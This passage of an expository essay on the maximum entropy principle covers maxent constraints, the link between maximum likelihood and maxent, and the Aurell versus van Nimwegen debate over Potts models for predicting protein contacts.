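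The linear forecast for the die, for instance, is not the maxent distribution for an expected score of 4.5, but it is the maxent distribution under a constraint built from its own probabilities. We assign each face minus the logarithm of its probability in the forecast, which gives 3.738, 2.514, 1.980, 1.634, 1.377 and 1.173 for faces 1 to 6, and require the expected value of these numbers to be 1.595, the forecast's entropy.

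If p gives some outcomes zero probability, we can add the constraint that those outcomes never occur and use the same argument for the rest. Even the die that shows only 4 and 5 is a maxent die for suitable constraints. Every model on a finite list maximizes entropy under some constraints, so the fact that a model does so is not enough to support it. We also need separate grounds for the constraints, and nobody has grounds for thinking that those six numbers average 1.595.

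The recipe that produces this constraint also produces the engineer's own constraint, on the average squared distance from the mean, when applied to the normal distribution. One could still object that the first constraint is contrived, while a mean and a variance are simple. The simplicity of a constraint may be a reason to prefer the model it leads to, but then the argument for the model is that it is simple, and entropy adds little to it.

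Shalizi's *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* mentions the same trick and a limit to it. Constraining the logarithm of a favourite density gives that density, but generally not the right family of densities when the constraint values change. For example, if a die has linear probabilities and an expected score of 4, the probability of a one is 0.095. If we instead keep the six numbers above and adjust their required average until the expected score is 4, maxent gives a one a probability of 0.080, and the probabilities are no longer linear. The engineer's defence avoids this problem because changing the mean and variance always gives another normal curve, but the defence of the Laplace distribution avoids it just as well.

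### Where constraints can get support

Physics provides the best examples of constraints with independent support. Consider a small system that exchanges energy with a much larger environment, where the total energy is fixed and all states of the whole are equally likely. The probability that the system is in a particular state with energy e is then proportional to the number of states available to the environment with the remaining energy. Since e is a tiny part of the total, the logarithm of that number falls almost linearly as e increases. The probability of the state is therefore nearly proportional to exp(−βe) for some constant β, which is the maxent distribution for a given expected energy. This argument explains both the exponential form and why energy is the quantity to constrain.

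In his notebook, Shalizi contrasts a physicist, who can measure a few overall quantities but not the individual molecules, with a data analyst, who has every measurement and chooses which averages to keep. Keeping only the chosen averages assumes that they are *sufficient statistics*, meaning that once we know them, the rest of the data gives no more information about the distribution. Shalizi thinks this may be a good assumption in a particular case, but that no general logic of inference requires it.

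Sometimes it is useful to look for the constraint after choosing the model. Brewer (2026) gives an example in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle* with 100 unknown quantities, each between 0 and 100. A flat prior implies that their average is almost certainly between 40 and 60, even though the prior looks neutral. If we knew that the expected average was some μ far below 100, maxent would give each quantity an exponential distribution with mean μ. But Brewer remarks that we would rarely know an expected value, because it is a property of the probability distribution and not of the quantities themselves.

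Statisticians therefore often give μ a prior of its own and average over it, which makes a *hierarchical model*. The result is a mixture of exponential distributions and does not itself have the exponential form, but Brewer shows that it is still a maxent distribution, under a constraint on the whole distribution of the average instead of its expected value. The mixture's density depends on the 100 quantities only through their average, so it spreads probability among combinations with the same average as evenly as the flat prior did. No other distribution that satisfies the constraint has more entropy.

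This is a justifying use, because people were already using such models and seldom used maxent to defend them. Brewer's result does show what the model assumes. For example, if ln μ is equally likely to be anywhere from −5 to 5, the logarithm of the average also has a nearly flat distribution, and the user can ask whether that is a reasonable belief about the average. If it is, the constraint has some independent support. If the user has no opinion, the result adds no support, because the same argument works for any prior whose density depends only on the average.

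### What the game gives a chosen model

Suppose someone has chosen an exponential family, for whatever reason, and fits it to data by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Write φ̄ᵢ for the sample average of φᵢ. Apart from a term that does not involve the parameters, the log-likelihood per observation is

λ₁φ̄₁ + … + λₖφ̄ₖ − ln Z(λ₁, …, λₖ).

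The slope with respect to λᵢ is φ̄ᵢ minus the model's expected value of φᵢ. The slopes are all zero when each expected value equals the corresponding sample average, and since the log-likelihood is concave, this is its maximum. But these are the same equations that determine the maxent distribution when we use the sample averages as constraints. The maximum-likelihood fit is therefore the maxent distribution for those averages. (If every throw of a die was a six, no finite λ solves the equation, but the likelihood keeps rising with λ and the probabilities approach the maxent answer.)

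The correspondence is well known. *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models* (Stein, Marks and Sander, 2015) derives it for models of biological data, and *Inverse Ising techniques to infer underlying mechanisms from data* (Zeng and Aurell, 2020) calls it a fundamental fact of inference in exponential families. It means that justifying the choice of exponential family in a maximum-likelihood fit is the same problem as justifying the choice of averages in maxent. *Finely tuned models sacrifice explanatory depth* (Azhar and Loeb, 2020) treats the choice between two models for the same limited data as a question about explanation. It favours the model whose predictions are less sensitive to its exact parameter values, and extra parameters generally count against a model.

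The game gives the fitted model a guarantee, whatever the reason for choosing it. If the engineer's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2 mm, her normal model has an average loss of 2.112 nats on the rods in her record. Its expected loss on future rods is the same under any distribution of errors with that mean and variance, and no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected loss over those distributions. The guarantee depends on the mean and variance staying the same. If the standard deviation rises to 3 mm, the expected loss rises to 2.737 nats.

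Is the fitted model also close to the truth? Let P be the true distribution, P\* the member of the family with the same expected values, and Q any other member. Then

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖P\*) + D(P\*‖Q),

because ln (P\*(x)/Q(x)) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the φ's and so has the same expected value under P and P\*. This makes P\* the member of the family closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. But the remaining error, D(P‖P\*), equals H(P\*) − H(P) and does not shrink with more data. For a die that shows only 4 and 5 it is about 0.92 nats, and the closest member of the family still gives a probability of 0.347 to a six that never comes up.

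The fit can fail in a worse way, when the model matches the observed averages but makes data like those observed extremely unlikely. Shalizi gives the example of exponential families of random networks, whose distributions often have two peaks, with the expected value in the improbable region between them. Biologists therefore have to check maxent models against something other than the averages they fitted, and *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) recommends testing a model's predictions of quantities that the constraints did not include.

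### Finding contacts in proteins

Cases are hardest to classify when researchers choose the constraints and the model together. In 2016, two biophysicists disagreed about one such case, maxent models of protein sequences.

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a particular shape. There are 20 kinds of amino acid. Related proteins in different species can differ in most of their amino acids and still fold in nearly the same way. Biologists arrange a family of related proteins in a table called an *alignment*, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. A 21st symbol marks gaps, where a sequence has no amino acid at that position.

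The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. If two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one can sometimes repair the effect of a harmful mutation at the other, so the two columns tend to vary together. But columns also vary together for indirect reasons. Stein, Marks and Sander illustrate this with three chemicals, where A reacts with B and B reacts with C. The amounts of A and C are correlated even though A and C never react. If the amounts are normally distributed, A and C have no direct link, and the correlation is 0.8 both between A and B and between B and C, then the correlation between A and C is 0.64.

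To separate direct from indirect connections, researchers fit a pairwise model to the whole alignment. For a sequence of amino acids a₁, …, a_L, it gives the probability

P(a₁, …, a_L) = exp(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)) / Z,

where the first sum runs over positions and the second over pairs of positions. The numbers hᵢ describe which amino acids position i favours. The *couplings* Jᵢⱼ describe which combinations positions i and j favour when everything else in the sequence stays the same. Physicists call this a *Potts model*. It is the maxent distribution when the constraints are the frequency of every amino acid at every position and of every pair of amino acids at every pair of positions.

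In *direct coupling analysis*, researchers rank pairs of positions by coupling strength and predict that the highest-ranked pairs touch. In Stein and colleagues' example, the human protein RAS, the 150 highest-ranked pairs match the structure found by experiment much better than the 150 pairs with the most mutual information. Mutual information measures dependence without separating direct from indirect connections.

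Stein and colleagues would ideally have included interactions among any number of positions, but they stopped at pairs because estimating the rest would take far too much data. Even a model limited to pairs has about 491,000 independent frequencies to match for a protein with 50 positions. Cocco, Feinauer and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Statistical Physics of Protein Sequences*, acknowledge that the choice of model contains an "important subjective element", because it depends largely on the amount of data and the biological question.

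### Aurell's objection

Aurell (2016), in *The Maximum Entropy Fallacy Redux?*, admires the success of direct coupling analysis but denies that maxent can justify it. Jaynes's rule is to maximize entropy subject to everything we know. Researchers who use direct coupling analysis know the entire alignment, not just the frequencies of single amino acids and pairs, so they discard part of what they know when they use the Potts model. Aurell calls this argument elementary but decisive.

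Discarding the rest would do no harm if the sequences came from a Potts model, because the frequencies would then be sufficient statistics and the alignment would contain no more information about the model's parameters. But this assumes the model that maxent was supposed to justify. If the sequences came from some other process, the fitted couplings need not correspond to anything in it. Aurell's example is a process with interactions among three positions but none between two. It will typically produce pair frequencies that lead to nonzero couplings.

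An example with three switches shows how this can happen. Suppose all three are on with probability 0.546, all three are off with probability 0.010, and each of the six other arrangements has probability 0.074. Any two switches are positively associated when the third is on and negatively associated to the same degree when it is off, so on average there is no interaction between pairs. Yet any two switches are both on 62% of the time, compared with 59% if they were independent. A maxent model that matches the single and pair frequencies therefore has a positive coupling between every pair, whether the third switch is on or off. It also assigns a probability of 0.040 to all three being off, four times the true probability.

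Real alignments also often contain long runs of gaps, where a sequence lacks a whole stretch of the chain. Such runs are very unlikely under the Potts model, and researchers improved their predictions of contacts by adding terms for them. The best methods in 2016 also used information about which local shapes the chain was likely to form. Aurell remarks that these methods in effect treat a computer program as known, rather than a finite list of constraints.

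He also raises an objection from physics. In one well-studied model, particles hop along a line, entering and leaving at the ends, and no two can occupy the same place. The rule involves only neighbouring places, but the long-run distribution has interactions among any number of places at any distance. One could obtain this distribution from maxent only by imposing an enormous number of different constraints, so that maximizing entropy becomes "in practice an empty concept". The example shows the weakness of the justifying use in a real scientific problem, since maxent can reproduce the distribution only for someone who already knows it.

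### Van Nimwegen's reply

In a companion article, *Inferring Contacting Residues within and between Proteins*, van Nimwegen (2016) replies that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of what a maxent distribution is. Following Jaynes, he holds that probabilities represent a state of information and are not properties of nature. On this view, the Potts distribution expresses only what follows from the pair frequencies, and is not a claim about how often sequences actually occur. If the model predicts contacts well, the pair frequencies contained enough information about contacts.

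He had met a similar puzzle as a doctoral student, when he used maxent to predict how a simulated population would evolve. The predictions were excellent, but he could show that the maxent distribution was wrong. It spread the population evenly over all genotypes with the same fitness, whereas mutation and selection made it cluster. He no longer finds this puzzling, because a distribution can be wrong about genotypes and still contain the information needed to predict fitness.

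Another simpler maxent model, used for protein families, takes only the frequencies at single positions and treats the positions as independent. Nobody believes they are independent, but such models are very good at recognizing new members of a family. These frequencies are not enough to design a new protein, because random sequences drawn from the model are very unlikely to fold properly.

Van Nimwegen responds to the complaint that researchers ignore part of what they know by saying that everybody does. Every model leaves out countless facts, such as who submitted each sequence to the database and whether that person was wearing a yellow sweater. Choosing which facts to include is a subjective part of science, but once we have chosen, maxent provides an objective way to work out the consequences.

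He also argues that wrong predictions are often the most useful. The runs of gaps showed that a relevant constraint was missing. Some pairs of positions with strong couplings did not touch within a single protein molecule, but turned out to touch when two copies joined together.

### Which points survive

Aurell is right that maxent gives no reason to keep only the pair frequencies. Van Nimwegen in effect agrees, since he calls the choice of information subjective. His yellow sweater example shows that some facts are safe to ignore, but triple frequencies and runs of gaps come from the same table as the pair frequencies and are not obviously irrelevant. Researchers left out triples mainly because they could not estimate their frequencies.

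Van Nimwegen is right that a model can be useful without being true. Grünwald similarly holds that a maxent distribution may be "wrong yet useful", but supports the distribution with a guarantee about losses, whereas van Nimwegen relies on an interpretation of probability. Aurell is less convincing in moving from the claim that maxent doesn't explain the Potts model's success to the claim that the success has nothing to do with maxent. The first claim may be true, but it doesn't imply the second, because the fitted Potts model is the maxent distribution for the pair frequencies.

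*Pseudolikelihood*, a popular way to fit the couplings, models how each position depends on all the others in every sequence. Aurell points out that it uses the full alignment rather than just pair frequencies, so its success does not prove that pair frequencies are enough. The result for RAS is better evidence, because the couplings there came from single and pair frequencies alone.

Contact prediction is also an indirect test of maxent. Van Nimwegen calls the ranking of pairs by coupling strength "rather ad hoc". A calculation that followed probability theory strictly would compare possible contact maps by how probable each one makes the alignment. That is too difficult in practice, so he suggests measuring how much worse the model fits when we remove the coupling between one pair of positions.

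His defence also means that no result can count against maxent, because it treats a success as showing that the information was sufficient and a failure as showing that some was missing. That is acceptable for a rule of calculation, but the successes then support the choice of constraints and give no additional reason to maximize entropy.

Researchers also correct the frequencies in the alignment before using them as constraints. Related sequences resemble each other partly because they have a recent common ancestor, so they are not independent samples. In the usual correction, which Cocco and colleagues describe, similar sequences share their weight, so that ten nearly identical ones count roughly as one. Two sequences count as similar if they differ at fewer than 20% to 30% of positions. Researchers adopted this threshold because it gave accurate and robust predictions of contacts. Van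 Nimwegen calls common descent the "elephant in the room" and thinks that treating it more rigorously might improve the predictions more than anything else.

### Later evidence

Aurell ended his article by asking why the method works at all, and whether evolution tends to produce distributions of the exponential form. Zeng and Aurell returned to this question in 2020 with simpler models in which each position has only two possible values. They still saw no general reason to expect the exponential form, because evolution need not behave like a physical system in equilibrium. But when they simulated mutation, selection, random drift and the mixing of genes through sex, the pairwise method worked only for some relative strengths of these forces, and in those cases the distribution was close to the exponential form.

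The Potts model lacked this kind of support in 2016. The support comes from an account of how sequences arise, and it indicates when the model should fail. It also shows that the true distribution is more relevant than van Nimwegen suggested, at least for someone who wants to know in advance whether pair frequencies will be enough.

Cocco and colleagues also describe evidence from artificial proteins. Experimenters shuffled the amino acids in an alignment while keeping the single and pair frequencies almost unchanged, and a substantial fraction of the resulting proteins worked. When they preserved only the single frequencies, the proteins did not work. This suggests that pair frequencies contain much of the information that matters for folding, although van Nimwegen had noted that the result concerned one example of a protein domain. Cocco and colleagues could only speculate that sequences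 drawn from a fitted Potts model would work as well.

*Selection of sequence motifs and generative Hopfield-Potts models for protein families* (2019) says that sequences drawn from such models should be statistically indistinguishable from natural ones. This can't be tested completely, so the paper proposes comparing the two on averages that were not used in the fitting. It also asks whether a model with fewer parameters could do equally well. That question makes sense if someone chose the model, but if the model was derived from everything known, dropping parameters would mean ignoring known facts.

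How well a pairwise maxent model of nerve cells works can depend on how many cells it covers. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, review such models of which cells fire together. Researchers used one to describe 40 cells in a salamander's retina, dividing time into 20-millisecond intervals, and such models could predict the joint behaviour of three cells well. With about 100 cells, the pairwise model began to fall short, and researchers added terms for groups of three.

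The couplings in these models describe statistical dependence, not physical connections. Two cells can have a strong coupling because both receive signals from an unrecorded third cell. Widening the time intervals can also make interactions among three or more cells important. So pair frequencies may not be enough to identify the physical connections, even where they describe the data adequately.

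### Telling the two uses apart

When someone defends a model by saying it maximizes entropy, it helps to ask whether the constraints were chosen before the model, what supports them apart from the model's convenience or success, and what other information the modeller left out. The table applies these questions to the main examples.

| Model | Did the constraints come first? | Support for the constraints | Information left out |
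|---|---|---|---|
| Die with a known expected score | Yes | Knowledge of the expected score | None |
| Small system in a large environment | Yes | Physical theory and measurement | None that the physicist can observe |
| Normal model of rod errors | No | The record supplies their values, but no reason to choose them | The rest of the record |
| Hierarchical model | No | Beliefs about the average, if the user has any | Depends on the case |
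| Potts model of proteins | The researchers chose both together | Enough data to estimate pairs, and later success at finding contacts | Triples of positions, runs of gaps, ancestry |

The best way to justify a normal curve depends on what information the engineer has. Suppose a supplier tells her only that the errors of another machine average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If she has reason to trust these figures and to weight equal intervals of length equally, she can derive the normal distribution from them, much as we derived the probabilities of the die. She has the full record for her own machine, so a better defence of the normal curve there would be to fit it and the Laplace curve to some of the rods and see which has the smaller loss on the others.
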